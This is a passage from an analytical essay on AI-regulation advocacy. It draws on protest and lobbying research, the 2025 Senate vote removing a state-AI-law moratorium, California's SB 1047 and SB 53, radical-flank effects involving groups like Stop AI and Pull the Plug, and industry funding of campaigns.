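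| Feature of the march | Importance of the issue | Agreement with the marchers | Intention to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 0.35* | 0.28* | 0.44* |
| Unity | 0.28* | 0.35* | 0.35* |
| Worthiness | 0.03 | 0.38* | 0.12 |
| Commitment | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.16 |

A united message therefore had about as much effect as a crowd ten times larger. That is encouraging for AI campaigners, who would find it much easier to agree on a message than to multiply their numbers. The San Francisco march of March 2026 drew about 200 people, fewer than the small march in the experiment.

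The experiment also gives some support to campaigners who oppose combining demands. Hardly any Belgian politicians opposed peace in Syria, so the second demand probably hurt the protest by making its message less clear. A popular extra demand could weaken an AI march in the same way.

These effects are small. Marches that scored high on all four of Tilly's features got an average agreement score of 6.4, compared with 5.3 for those that scored low on all four. The politicians' own views mattered far more. The model predicted a score of 8.6 from a French-speaking left-wing specialist who strongly favoured asylum seekers, and 2.4 from that politician's exact opposite. Wouters and Walgrave found no sign that the features worked better on some politicians than on others, but a sample of this size could easily miss modest differences.

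Diversity had no clear effect, so Wouters and Walgrave left the detailed results out of their article. Diversity still matters for comparing coalitions with unified movements, because they varied it separately from unity. Half of the united marches included many associations, roughly like a coalition with one demand. They never told politicians whether one organisation or several had planned the march. The experiment is therefore evidence for unity of demand, but it doesn't show whether unity of organisation adds anything.

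The politicians knew the reports were fictional, and they described what they might do, which is easier than doing it. Most of them also had firm opinions on asylum. Wouters and Walgrave think protests could have more influence on newer issues, where politicians' views are less settled. AI might be such an issue, although nobody has shown this with a comparable test.

A larger experiment found that numbers mattered less. Leuschner (2024) described imaginary protests to 1,003 Belgian local politicians, varying how peaceful and how large the protests were and how easily the politicians could act on the demand. *Experimental Evidence from Belgium on Local Politicians' Engagement with Protests* reports that politicians were most responsive to peaceful protests, while a protest's size mainly affected what they would raise within their own parties. Crowd size may matter less to local councillors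 than to members of parliament because councillors can't change national law.

Studies of real protests find that size matters, but they cannot isolate its effect as an experiment can. Walgrave and Vliegenthart, in *The Complex Agenda-Setting Power of Protest*, followed 25 issues in Belgium from 1993 to 2000. They found that the number and size of demonstrations affected how much attention an issue later received in parliament, government and legislation, partly through the media. But issues that draw large crowds may be ones that politicians were about to take up anyway.

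Ordinary citizens may care more about diversity than politicians do. *The Persuasive Power of Protest* (Wouters, 2019) adds diversity to Tilly's four features and argues that a varied crowd helps win public support by making the marchers' identity more attractive. If so, a diverse march could influence politicians indirectly, by first changing their voters' minds.

### What happens when coalitions lobby

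Lobbyists often form coalitions, which suggests that they find them useful, but the first studies, in the mid-2000s, found either no link or a negative one between lobbying in a coalition and winning. Later research asked which coalitions win, and when. All of this research is observational, because researchers cannot assign groups to coalitions at random and can only compare coalitions that formed on their own.

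In *When Diversity Works*, Junk (2019) studied 122 coalitions on 50 issues in Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the UK. She looked at how many kinds of interests, such as businesses and charities, each coalition united and whether it got the policy it wanted. Diverse coalitions did better than uniform ones on issues that attracted a lot of lobbying, but worse on issues that attracted less.

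Junk offers two explanations. When many groups are watching an issue, politicians worry more about making a decision that lacks broad support. Members of a diverse coalition also have more reason to overcome their differences when they face strong competition. When few groups are watching, the coalition still has to spend time on meetings and compromises, but politicians don't much care how broad the coalition is.

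For AI, this suggests that unlikely allies help most when a decision is about to become a public fight. A vote on whether states may regulate AI at all is a likely example. Two or three groups with similar aims and the right experts may be better suited to work on the detailed wording of an audit standard, which few people will read.

Government agencies often settle that kind of detail when they write the rules that put American laws into effect. In 2012, Nelson and Yackee reported that coalitions influenced these rules when their members agreed on a position and some of them could supply technical information. This fits the Belgian result on unity, though agency officials probably think less about votes than about whether a rule will work and survive a challenge.

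*Diverse Lobbying Coalitions and Influence in Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking* (Dwidar, 2021) examined comments that organisations had signed together on nearly 350 rules proposed between 2005 and 2015. Agencies favoured recommendations from coalitions with many types of organisation, but gave no such preference to bipartisan coalitions or to those dominated by business. A coalition of a union, a hospital association and a consumer group is diverse in this sense even if all its members support the same party. Bipartisan support is likely to matter more to a senator who needs votes from the other party than to an agency.

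The White House's budget office usually reviews a major US rule before it takes effect, which gives lobbyists another chance to influence it. In *Influence and the Administrative Process*, Haeder and Yackee (2015) studied more than 1,500 rules that went through this review and found that lobbying was associated with changes to the rules. A change was more likely when only business groups lobbied, but not when only public interest groups did. This is a serious problem for campaigners who want to resist a developer-led agenda, because they could win a law after a public fight and then lose much of it if only companies lobby during the review.

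Groups with little money have a particular reason to look for unlikely allies. Phinney (2017), in *Strange Bedfellows*, argues that advocates for low-income Americans used diverse coalitions to make up for their lack of money before the welfare reform of 1996. Partners brought different resources and showed officials who supported a proposal. The advocates chose different partners for different issues rather than trying to keep one alliance together for the whole reform.

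The argument over the "family cap" in US welfare reform shows how a diverse alliance can influence officials. Republicans in the House wanted to deny extra benefits to mothers who had another child while on welfare. Anti-abortion groups feared this would lead to more abortions, while women's groups and anti-poverty campaigners thought it would punish poor families. In September 1995 the Senate took the cap out of its bill, and the final law left the decision to the states. The same allies could not stop the reform as a whole, which ended the federal guarantee of cash support for poor families.

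These studies make it plausible that diverse coalitions can help, but the direction of cause is uncertain. Heaney and Leifeld, in *Contributions by Interest Groups to Lobbying Coalitions*, argue that groups may put more into a bipartisan coalition because they take bipartisanship as a sign that it will win. If so, a proposal that is already popular will attract more kinds of supporters and more work from each. A researcher who compares it with an unpopular proposal could easily credit the coalition with success that came from the proposal's popularity.

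Mahoney and Baumgartner (2015) also warn against looking at one group at a time. They find that American officials respond to who is lined up on each side of a conflict, not to the resources of individual lobbying groups. Active support from other officials is one of the clearest signs of a side's strength. This helps explain why AI campaigners with far less money than their opponents won an important vote in 2025.

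### The 99 to 1 vote on state AI laws

In May 2025, Republicans in the US House of Representatives added a clause to a large tax and spending bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Supporters said companies could not work under fifty different sets of rules. Opponents pointed out that Congress had passed hardly any AI rules of its own, so blocking state laws would often have left no rules in their place.

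Few people noticed the clause at first. The House passed the bill by a single vote on 22 May. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who voted for it, later said she hadn't known the clause was there and would have opposed it. Opposition to the clause then grew quickly among people who agreed on little else.

| Who objected | What they did | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| 40 attorneys general from both parties | Wrote to Congress in May | States would lose the power to protect their consumers |
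| 141 organisations, including civil rights and labour groups | Signed a letter drafted by Demand Progress, a progressive campaign group | Companies would not have to answer for harm done by their systems |
| 260 state legislators from all 50 states | Wrote to Congress in June | States needed to be able to respond to new problems |
| 17 Republican governors | Wrote to their party's leaders in Congress on 27 June | Washington should not overrule the states |
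| Child-safety groups | Lobbied senators | States were passing laws on chatbots and social media |
| Actors and musicians | Spoke out publicly | Tennessee and other states protected performers' voices and likenesses |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | Wrote a newspaper article | Ten years was too long, and Congress should first require companies to be open about safety |

The objectors shared an unusually simple demand, which was to remove the clause. A governor didn't have to agree with Demand Progress about corporate power to support it, and a musician didn't need a view on extinction. This was an incompletely theorised agreement, though nobody had to negotiate it, because the House had already written the text they all opposed.

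The objectors coordinated only in part. The organisations on the Demand Progress letter clearly worked together, and so did the officials within their own groups. But no committee spoke for all the objectors, and nobody could have promised senators that the objections would stop in return for a concession.

At the end of June, Senator Ted Cruz, the clause's main defender, sought a compromise. In the Senate's version, states would lose access to some federal broadband money if they regulated AI. Cruz and Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, agreed to shorten the ban to five years and exempt laws on child safety and performers' likenesses, as long as those laws didn't place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. The offer targeted two of the objecting groups and might have separated them from the rest. But child-safety advocates thought the condition could undo the exemption,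 and opponents on the right, including Donald Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon, still wanted the whole clause removed. Blackburn withdrew from the deal within about a day.

Early on 1 July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the clause. Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote to keep it, and even Cruz voted to remove it.

The 99 votes against the clause make the campaign look stronger than it was. If all 47 Democrats were opposed, four Republicans were enough to defeat the clause. Once Blackburn had left the deal, other Republicans had little reason to go on record for a provision that was going to lose. Perhaps 90 of the 99 votes are therefore almost no evidence of what persuaded anyone. The first few Republicans' reasons for opposing the clause are more interesting.

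Several things besides the breadth of the opposition could have done so. Blackburn represents Nashville's music industry, and Tennessee had passed a law to protect singers' voices the year before. Senators from rural states had reason to worry about broadband money. Republican leaders badly wanted to pass the tax bill, and the clause had become an obstacle to it. Some senators believe that states should make their own laws, and they would probably have objected to a similar clause on another subject.

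Even so, the letters probably helped. The one from seventeen Republican governors was likely to change a Republican senator's judgment, because the governors could have been expected to side with their party. It also made it hard to dismiss the opposition as a progressive campaign. The case fits Junk's results well, since the clause passed the House while few people were watching and failed in the Senate once many were. It is weaker evidence for Leicht's view that public support worked because it looked spontaneous, since senators knew that professional campaign groups had been busy for weeks.

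### Later attempts to override state laws

Supporters of a federal override tried again in November 2025, when Republican leaders in the House considered adding one to the annual defence bill. Trump called for a single federal standard. Thirty-six attorneys general and many state legislators wrote to Congress to object, and in early December the House leadership gave up on using that bill.

On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered too burdensome. States with laws on the list could lose some broadband funding. A president cannot cancel a state law by order, so the laws stayed in force unless a court blocked them or Congress acted.

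The order also called for a proposal to Congress that should leave alone state laws on child safety, most data centre matters and state governments' use of AI. In its recommendations, published in March 2026, the White House again asked Congress to override state laws that placed undue burdens on AI, while leaving states free to protect children and decide where data centres could go.

These exceptions threaten the opposition more than the original clause did. Everyone had a reason to resist a ban on nearly all state AI laws. Parents' groups and neighbours of data centres have less reason to resist a ban that leaves their laws alone, but it would still affect groups concerned with catastrophic risk, discrimination and work. Cunningham's research on divided movements would predict this kind of offer. An override with exceptions would force the coalition to decide whether its members will defend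 one another's laws, which it never had to do in 2025.

States kept legislating in the meantime. The unions could lose the workplace AI bills that Newsom signed in September 2026, for example, because these regulate employers' use of algorithms and don't fall under the exceptions for children or data centres.

### California's SB 1047

A broad coalition had already lost an important fight in California over Senate Bill 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024. The bill would have applied to AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan and be able to shut a model down. The state's attorney general could have sued them if they broke the rules and a model caused a catastrophe.

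The bill had diverse supporters. Its sponsors included the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which works on catastrophic risk, and the youth group Encode. SAG-AFTRA backed it, as did the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, more than a hundred current and former employees of AI companies, and Elon Musk. Both houses of the state legislature passed it by wide margins, but Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

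In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill singled out models by their cost and computing power, regardless of whether they were used in risky settings. He argued that smaller models might prove just as dangerous and that the public could get a false sense of security. The objection is reasonable, although cost was a rough way to identify the models the sponsors feared most.

The opposition was also broad. It included OpenAI, Google and Meta, Nancy Pelosi and eight other Democratic members of Congress from California, and the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li. Mahoney and Baumgartner would expect the governor to look at the whole conflict, in which prominent members of his own party were on both sides and a major local industry was mostly opposed. In the Senate fight of 2025, by contrast, sitting officials from both parties overwhelmingly sided with the campaigners.

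A coalition broad enough to block a bill may be too weak to pass one, because a bill must survive every stage to become law. The supporters of SB 1047 had to win in the state Assembly, in the state Senate and with the governor. If they had a 70% chance at each stage, and the stages were independent, their chance of winning all three was only 34%. They won in both chambers, but the governor vetoed the bill. The opponents of the federal clause needed to win only one stage, and they stopped it in the US Senate after losing in the House.

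Twelve days before he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom signed two laws that restrict the use of digital copies of performers. SAG-AFTRA, which also supported SB 1047, had campaigned for both laws. Newsom therefore met the actors' own demand while rejecting the bill that people worried about catastrophe wanted. There is no sign that SAG-AFTRA traded one for the other, and it kept asking Newsom to sign SB 1047. But a governor can satisfy part of a coalition without any of its members agreeing to a deal.

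Wiener introduced another, narrower bill, SB 53, in early 2025. At first it covered only public computing and protections for employees who raise concerns. In June a group of experts Newsom had appointed, including Li, published their final report. The next month Wiener added requirements for large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. SB 53 doesn't include the earlier bill's liability for catastrophes or its requirement that developers be able to shut a model down. Anthropic endorsed it, and Newsom signed it in September 2025.

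## When some groups are more militant than others

In the experiment with Belgian politicians, the people who broke shop windows were on the same march as everyone else. In a real movement, one group may break windows while a group in another city asks a minister for a meeting. The first group's behaviour can still change how the minister sees the second. Sociologists call this the radical flank effect.

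Militants can help or harm the moderates in their movement, according to Haines in *Radical Flank Effects*. They help if they make the moderates look reasonable by comparison. If protesters have just blocked a company's front door, the company may be more willing to talk to people who only want safety tests, although it may then settle with them alone. Militants harm the moderates if people assume that everyone in the movement behaves like the militants. Haines adds that outsiders decide who counts as radical based on a group's aims, language and tactics. For example, a legislator may consider a blockade extreme even if a climate activist considers it restrained.

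### Civil rights funding, 1957 to 1970

Many people believed that Black radicals had damaged the American civil rights movement by provoking a white backlash. The sociologist Herbert Haines tested this by examining the outside income of seven major civil rights organisations between 1957 and 1970. The donors he counted included individuals, churches, unions, foundations, companies and government (Morgan, 1990, *An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions*).

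Moderate organisations such as the NAACP gained income as other groups became more militant, which suggests that white donors had not turned against the whole movement. Haines concludes in *Black Radicals and the Civil Rights Mainstream, 1954-1970* that radicalism helped the mainstream organisations and advanced many of their goals. The militants did less well. The Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee, for instance, lost many of its donors after it took up Black Power in 1966.

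The timing fits a helpful radical flank effect, but donors had other reasons to give in those years, including televised police attacks on peaceful marchers. Donors also aren't typical voters. Omar Wasow found that violent protests in the same period pushed some white voters towards the Republicans in 1968. The NAACP could therefore have gained money while its allies in Congress lost votes.

### Experiments on tactics and aims

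Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, avoided the problem of timing by using invented groups. Each participant read about two organisations in the same movement. The first had either moderate or radical aims and used either moderate or radical tactics. The second was always the same moderate group, so any differences in how participants rated it were probably due to what they had read about the first.

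The first experiment, on animal rights, had 1,116 participants, split equally among Republicans, Democrats and independents. The radical aim was to end all human use of animals, and the moderate one was to improve factory farms. Activists using radical tactics blocked traffic, poured blood on delivery trucks and sometimes advocated violence against farmers. Those using moderate tactics held marches and teach-ins.

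The second experiment, with 1,656 participants, was about climate change. The radical aim was to end the use of fossil fuels within a year, and the radical tactics were damaging company property and throwing stones and bottles at employees' cars.

The table shows how people rated the unchanging moderate group. The last column gives each difference divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much people's answers varied.

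| Rating of the moderate group | Other group used moderate tactics | Other group used radical tactics | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal rights: support (7-point scale) | 5.01 | 5.25 | 0.14 |
| Animal rights: identification | 4.09 | 4.44 | 0.19 |
| Climate: support (100-point scale) | 69.31 | 73.15 | 0.14 |
| Climate: identification | 53.78 | 59.02 | 0.17 |
| Climate: willingness to act for the group | 48.88 | 53.13 | 0.13 |

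These gains were small but consistent, and they didn't depend on which party people supported. Radical aims, by contrast, made almost no difference to support for the moderate group. This suggests that demanding a ban on superintelligence won't, by itself, make safety audits look like a compromise.

Radical tactics reduced support for the group that used them. In the animal rights experiment, that support fell from 3.94 to 2.99, about four times as much as support for the moderate group rose.

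The experiments leave out much of what happens in a real dispute. Participants read about the two groups one after the other, which makes a contrast easy to see, and no company told them that the groups were the same. Simpson and colleagues accept that the effect could shrink or even reverse if opponents convinced people of this. The radical tactics also mixed blockades with property damage or threats of violence, so the results can't show what a peaceful blockade would do.

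Other experiments mostly show that militants harm their own standing, but the results are mixed on whether they also harm the rest of their movement. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes six experiments by Willer, Feinberg and a colleague in which extreme protests made people identify less with the cause. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) reports two studies, of 178 Australian students and 511 British adults, that compared a peaceful rally with a protest in which activists blockaded and spray-painted a property. The blockade could put people off the activists, but the researchers found no evidence that it reduced support for the climate movement.

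*The Radical Flank*, by Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, reports two experiments with different results. When 485 people read about a British campus protest, the presence of militants raised support for the moderates. When 455 people read about an American campaign against fracking, the militants' presence lowered support for the militants themselves instead.

Armed violence has a worse record. Erica Chenoweth and Kurt Schock (2015) compared 106 mainly nonviolent campaigns, such as attempts to overthrow a government, and found that armed groups fighting for the same cause did not improve a campaign's chance of success. The armed groups seemed to reduce that chance indirectly, because fewer people took part in the peaceful campaign.

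### Just Stop Oil and Friends of the Earth

From 7 to 11 November 2022, members of the British climate group Just Stop Oil stopped traffic on the M25, the motorway around London, by climbing onto the gantries above it. In *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations*, Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues (2024) used the protest to look for a radical flank effect outside the laboratory. The polling company YouGov questioned 1,741 people just before the protest and 1,415 of them again afterwards.

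Support for Friends of the Earth, a much more moderate organisation than Just Stop Oil, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%, according to Social Change Lab, which commissioned the surveys. People whose awareness of Just Stop Oil grew more also tended to increase their support for Friends of the Earth more, with the support score rising 0.09 points for each extra point of awareness.

However, average awareness rose by only 0.21 points, because most people had already heard of Just Stop Oil. Multiplying the two figures gives an average gain in support of about 0.02 points, whereas support rose by 0.06. Even if the whole link were causal, the protest would explain only about a third of the increase.

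The COP27 climate summit, which began the day before the blockade, may explain some of the rest. It might even explain part of the link, since people who followed the news closely that fortnight would have heard more about both events. Social Change Lab replies that if the summit were responsible, one might expect greater awareness of Just Stop Oil to go with greater support for climate policies, and it did not. That answers the objection fairly well, but it also means that Friends of the Earth became more popular without the protest increasing support for its policies.

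*Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience* (Berglund, Davis and Finnerty, 2026) covers Just Stop Oil's whole three-year campaign. The campaign was extremely good at getting attention. In April 2023, the climate group Extinction Rebellion held a march at least a hundred times larger than any Just Stop Oil protest, but it got less coverage than Just Stop Oil's small disruptions that month.

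Only 16% of the public had a favourable view of Just Stop Oil. In a survey of 250 people, 83% had heard of the group, but only 17 people could roughly describe its aim, an end to new oil and gas licences. Berglund and colleagues found no lasting turn against climate policy.

British ministers linked Just Stop Oil to a moderate party, which no one had done in the experiments. The energy secretary, Grant Shapps, called the Labour Party the "political wing of Just Stop Oil" because it opposed new licences. Labour still won the 2024 election. The government also used the group to justify tougher protest laws, which apply to moderate campaigners too. In July 2024 a court sentenced five Just Stop Oil activists to between four and five years in prison.

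### Expelling militants or keeping a distance

A single organisation can remove people quickly. The Center for AI Safety parted with John Sherman, its director of public engagement, a little over two weeks after hiring him, when clips emerged of him saying that the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn down the laboratories. Sherman said he regretted the wording and had meant that the public would want to shut the race down.

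The same power makes the leaders responsible for everyone they keep. If one branch of a unified movement blocks a road, the public has no separate moderate group to compare it with. On the scale used in the animal rights experiment, the movement risks losing nearly a point, as the militants did, with no moderate group to gain a quarter of a point.

Coalition members can't call off an ally's blockade, but they can criticise it and still benefit in that way, as long as the public can tell them apart. Social Change Lab suspects the effect works best in large movements, where the distinction between militants and moderates is clear. Friends of the Earth had been campaigning in Britain for about fifty years before the M25 protests. AI groups are new, and a passer-by could easily confuse PauseAI, Stop AI and Pull the Plug.

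Simpson and colleagues suggest that moderates might benefit from drawing attention to militants whose tactics differ from theirs. This could easily go wrong. If a group condemned blockades in public but welcomed them in private, its opponents would have good evidence that it was working with the militants.

### Stop AI

PauseAI does not allow civil resistance, meaning deliberate but peaceful law-breaking such as blocking a doorway. Guido Reichstadter and Sam Kirchner, who met through PauseAI, wanted to use it and went on to found Stop AI in San Francisco, as Farahn Morgan (2026) recounts in UnHerd. Its members want a permanent international ban on AI as capable as people, and have blocked office entrances and chained doors shut. Techdirt reports that Stop AI calls itself non-violent and modelled itself on Just Stop Oil and Extinction Rebellion.

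PauseAI's rule meant that the blockades were not held in its name, but the rule could not prevent them. PauseAI probably also lost whatever influence it had over the people who wanted them.

Stop AI then had the same problem with its own members. Reichstadter left in August 2025 amid internal disputes, and the following month he began a 30-day hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters. That autumn the group elected a new leader, Matthew Hall, who wanted to talk about more than extinction. Kirchner, apparently frustrated by the change, stormed out of a planning meeting in November. The same month, OpenAI told staff at its headquarters to shelter in place because of him, Fortune (2026) reported, and a judge issued a warrant for his arrest after he missed a court hearing. Once he had left, the group could no longer use its rules to control him.

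The consequences of peaceful law-breaking have also become more severe. In August 2026 Wynd Kaufmyn went to jail for blocking the entrance to OpenAI's headquarters. The Guardian believed she was the first anti-AI protester jailed for direct action.

### Pull the Plug and PauseAI

Pull the Plug, which launched in Britain in January 2026, has about 300 members and advocates direct action, according to an October Guardian report reposted by the Argentine site Formosa Deportiva. Some of its activists came from Just Stop Oil and Extinction Rebellion. Shortly before the report, four of them went to a London hotel where an executive from the chip maker Nvidia was due to speak at a dinner. Two unfurled a banner and shouted while another filmed, until staff pushed them out. The woman filming was a bartender called Emma, who had never done anything like it. She wanted to show people that they didn't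 have to feel powerless.

In September another member had stood on a chair at an AI conference and made a speech that received 153,000 likes on Instagram. She probably reached far more people than the joint march with PauseAI in February, which drew about 300 at its peak. It is less clear what viewers thought she wanted. According to the Turkish report *Londra'da yapay zeka etkinliği, Pull the Plug eylemiyle kesintiye uğradı*, her speech covered extinction, drought caused by data centres and the power of billionaires. Pull The Plug's *About Us* gives the group's main demand as citizens' assemblies on AI whose decisions would bind the government. Like Just Stop Oil, the group may become known for its interruptions rather than its demand.

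PauseAI's chief executive, Maxime Fournes, told the Guardian that direct action was "extremely counterproductive". He expects it to cause "an immune response" in society and help AI companies portray campaigners as criminals, turning the public against the whole movement. The Guardian quoted him just after describing activists who had glued themselves to roads, so he may be less worried about milder protests, such as interrupting a dinner.

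The research only partly supports his view. Militants do make themselves unpopular, but neither the experiments of Simpson and colleagues nor the Just Stop Oil surveys found that they turned people against moderate groups. His point about the companies is stronger. The experiments had no opponent trying to blame one group for another's actions, and British ministers showed how readily a real opponent will try. PauseAI is also small and little known, which makes it easier to misrepresent than Friends of the Earth. It has good reason to stay out of blockades itself, but nobody has measured whether Pull the Plug's interruptions are hurting it.

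The two groups have cooperated despite their disagreement. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* names Frieda Lurken, a co-founder of Extinction Rebellion, as one of Pull the Plug's founders, so PauseAI organised the February march with someone who had long experience of civil disobedience. Because the march was lawful, PauseAI could keep its rule and still benefit from a larger crowd.

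PauseAI can't control what its partners encourage marchers to do. In *MARCH AGAINST THE MACHINES*, Extinction Rebellion UK lists PauseAI and Pull the Plug together and encourages readers to find groups that organise nonviolent direct action. Pull the Plug called a march of that name for 5 December 2026, and its *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* page includes options to help with "Action Planning" or "Action Taking". Someone who signs up for a peaceful march could quite easily end up joining a disruptive action, such as interrupting a dinner.

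### The attack on Sam Altman's house

Early on 10 April 2026, somebody threw a petrol bomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside the company's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in. His bag reportedly contained a manifesto with the names and home addresses of other AI executives.

Pull the Plug had never done anything of this kind. People who block a doorway break the law openly, without hurting anyone, and usually expect to be arrested. A petrol bomb thrown at a house at night could have killed the people inside.

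Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports that the suspect had posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public Discord server over about two years. PauseAI said it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment". Its control over chapters and their use of its name was little help, because anyone can join a public chat server. The man's posts didn't make him a representative of PauseAI, but they were enough to bring the organisation into coverage of the attack. Leicht has a similar fear that protesters could damage the standing of AI safety experts.

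Some critics blamed the wider message. Weiss-Blatt told Fortune that apocalyptic talk about AI can radicalise anxious young people even if nobody calls for violence. In the same article, Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism, warned against confusing people who want to destroy technology violently with those who want regulation or a pause. Transformer says that decades of warnings about climate change have not led to a comparable wave of attacks on oil executives, and argues that political organising gives angry people a better option than violence. The climate comparison is reassuring but not conclusive, because few climate campaigners say that a handful of named executives may soon kill everyone.

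Reactions outside the movement were less restrained. Some social media users joked about the attack or offered to pay the suspect's bail. Within two days police also arrested two people, reportedly unconnected with the suspect, on suspicion of shooting at Altman's house. The same month somebody fired at the home of an Indianapolis politician in protest at plans for a data centre. In September vandals smashed windows at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, and at a nearby software company. Wilkins (2026) reported in *Protestors Ransack AI Lab* that they left graffiti calling on people to "burn the data centers".

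Neither a unified movement nor a coalition can expel people who never joined it. Leaders can condemn an attack quickly, as PauseAI did, and report threats to the police. They can also give supporters lawful and reasonably satisfying things to do. Lubrano expects more people to turn to violence if governments ignore demands for accountability over AI, so a movement that offered its angriest supporters only petitions might lose some of them to worse groups.

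Most AI safety campaigners remain cautious. Pho (2026), in *From hunger strikes to human barricades*, describes a gap between how urgent they say the danger is and how willing they are to take drastic measures. Campaigners can be cautious and still believe their own warnings, because someone who thinks AI could kill everyone has good reason to avoid tactics that would make a ban less likely. Fournes objects to direct action on the grounds that it would have this effect.

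## How developers' priorities enter a movement

Fournes fears that militants will help AI companies discredit campaigners. Companies can also influence campaigners by offering them money, jobs, information, public agreement or a seat on a committee. A group may well do more good with a company's help, but each offer can give the company some say in which problems the group works on and which remedies it proposes.

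| Channel | What the company gives | What the group may give up | What would show influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donations | Money from the company, its founders or its staff | Demands that would hurt the donor | The group softens a demand after the gift, and similar groups without such gifts do not |
| Jobs | Salaries and careers | Criticism of likely employers | People stop criticising a company once they or their friends work there |
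| Access | Unreleased models and internal data | Freedom to publish | The company decides what to cut, and bad news appears late or never |
| Joint bodies | A seat and a hearing | Staff time, and demands the companies would block | The body recommends only what its companies already do |
| Language | Public support for the cause | Control over what its words mean | The group starts to treat the company's version of a demand as its own |

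### Donations

Donors and groups often agree before any money changes hands, so a gift alone is weak evidence that the donor changed the group's views. Donations can also change a movement without changing anybody's mind. Suppose ten groups have £100,000 each, and three want safety tests while seven want a pause. A developer that prefers tests gives the three groups £1 million between them, which raises their share of the movement's money from 30% to 65%. They can then hire more staff and answer more calls from journalists, so officials will hear much more about tests.

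The best-documented sums in 2025 and 2026 went into American elections. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a political committee that can spend unlimited amounts on elections but can't coordinate with candidates. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) describes its aim as discouraging AI regulation. It began in August 2025 with more than $100 million from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The group says it raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, according to *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026).

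Leading the Future has struggled to achieve its aims. By mid-October 2026 the committee had spent $28.4 million, including $8.2 million to oppose Alex Bores, a candidate for Congress in New York. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, has since endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. The committee reported no new donations in the third quarter of 2026, and Greg Brockman withdrew a $25 million gift after OpenAI staff objected.

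Committees that want stricter rules also take money from the industry. In February 2026 Anthropic announced a gift of $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI regulation. Hashim and Irwin report that Public First gave another $3 million in October to a super PAC backing Scott Wiener. Employees of OpenAI and Anthropic also helped to fund the opposition to Leading the Future, a committee that OpenAI's president had helped to start.

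Wiener introduced SB 1047 two years before Anthropic's gift to Public First, so he clearly didn't take up AI safety to please the company. The gift could still work like the £1 million in the example, by helping politicians whose proposals Anthropic can accept. An issue on which companies and campaigners disagree would be a harder test. In June 2026 two members of the House proposed a bill that would turn the most ambitious state rules on advanced AI into federal law and, in return, override many state AI laws. In *The Flood*, Leicht calls that override a long-standing industry request. A campaign group might accept the trade on its merits, but if groups funded by developers accepted it and similar groups without that funding refused, the developers' influence would be a likely explanation.

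Donors can influence a group without asking for anything. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that much of the money for AI safety depends on the value of AI companies, because it comes from their employees, the OpenAI Foundation and wealthy people with large investments in AI. Suppose a donor owns $10 million of shares in a developer and gives a group 2% of their value each year, which is $200,000. If the group wins a pause and the shares fall by 80%, the size of crash that Chen asks about, the gift shrinks to $40,000, so the group loses most of its income from that donor by succeeding. One person Chen consulted thought a crash might not matter much, because money for AI safety would be less urgently needed afterwards. Even so, the group would still have a reason to avoid upsetting the donor beforehand.

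Leicht expects this money to grow quickly as AI companies sell shares to the public and their employees become rich. Only a handful of advocacy organisations in Washington are ready to receive it, and he thinks they have a strong incentive to keep newcomers out. He also fears that suddenly and visibly giving so much money to so few groups could provoke a backlash, which is another reason he wants more varied organisations.

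Some donors are unknown. Organisers of Pull the Plug said that an anonymous person who works in the AI industry backs the group, according to a Guardian report that Formosa Deportiva reposted. The report adds that tech insiders fund several campaigns against the acceleration of AI. Pull the Plug does not appear to be holding back, since its activists interrupt industry dinners, and its *About Us* page says it also raises money from members, foundations and individuals. But because the funder is anonymous, outsiders can't tell whether the group is sparing the funder's employer, even though they can list the companies it has targeted, which include OpenAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia.

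In *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* (November 2026), Gates collected descriptions of grassroots groups and judged the groups "very underfunded" compared with other parts of AI safety. Most groups wrote their own descriptions, which nobody verified, and Gates once founded a grassroots group, Humans in Control, so the piece is partly advocacy by an interested party.

Differences in funding support Gates, though. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, now offers up to $20 million to a single new organisation working on technical AI safety or its infrastructure, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 451*. That is more than 30 times what PauseAI spent between 2023 and mid-2026. Funders may simply doubt that protests work. A fundraiser for PauseAI US has accused Open Philanthropy of holding back because it wanted Anthropic to win, but that is one disappointed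 applicant's view. Whatever the reason, research that developers can use gets paid staff, while campaigns for things they would dislike rely largely on volunteers. Gates adds that poor groups can become too anxious about money to act boldly. They would presumably also find it harder to refuse a company's offer.

### Jobs

Companies hire many of the people who might otherwise campaign against them. In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024) examine how the field attracts people and produces knowledge through online forums, careers advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions. They argue that these activities reinforce one another and sustain a community with shared convictions, whose members spread through technology companies, universities and policy organisations.

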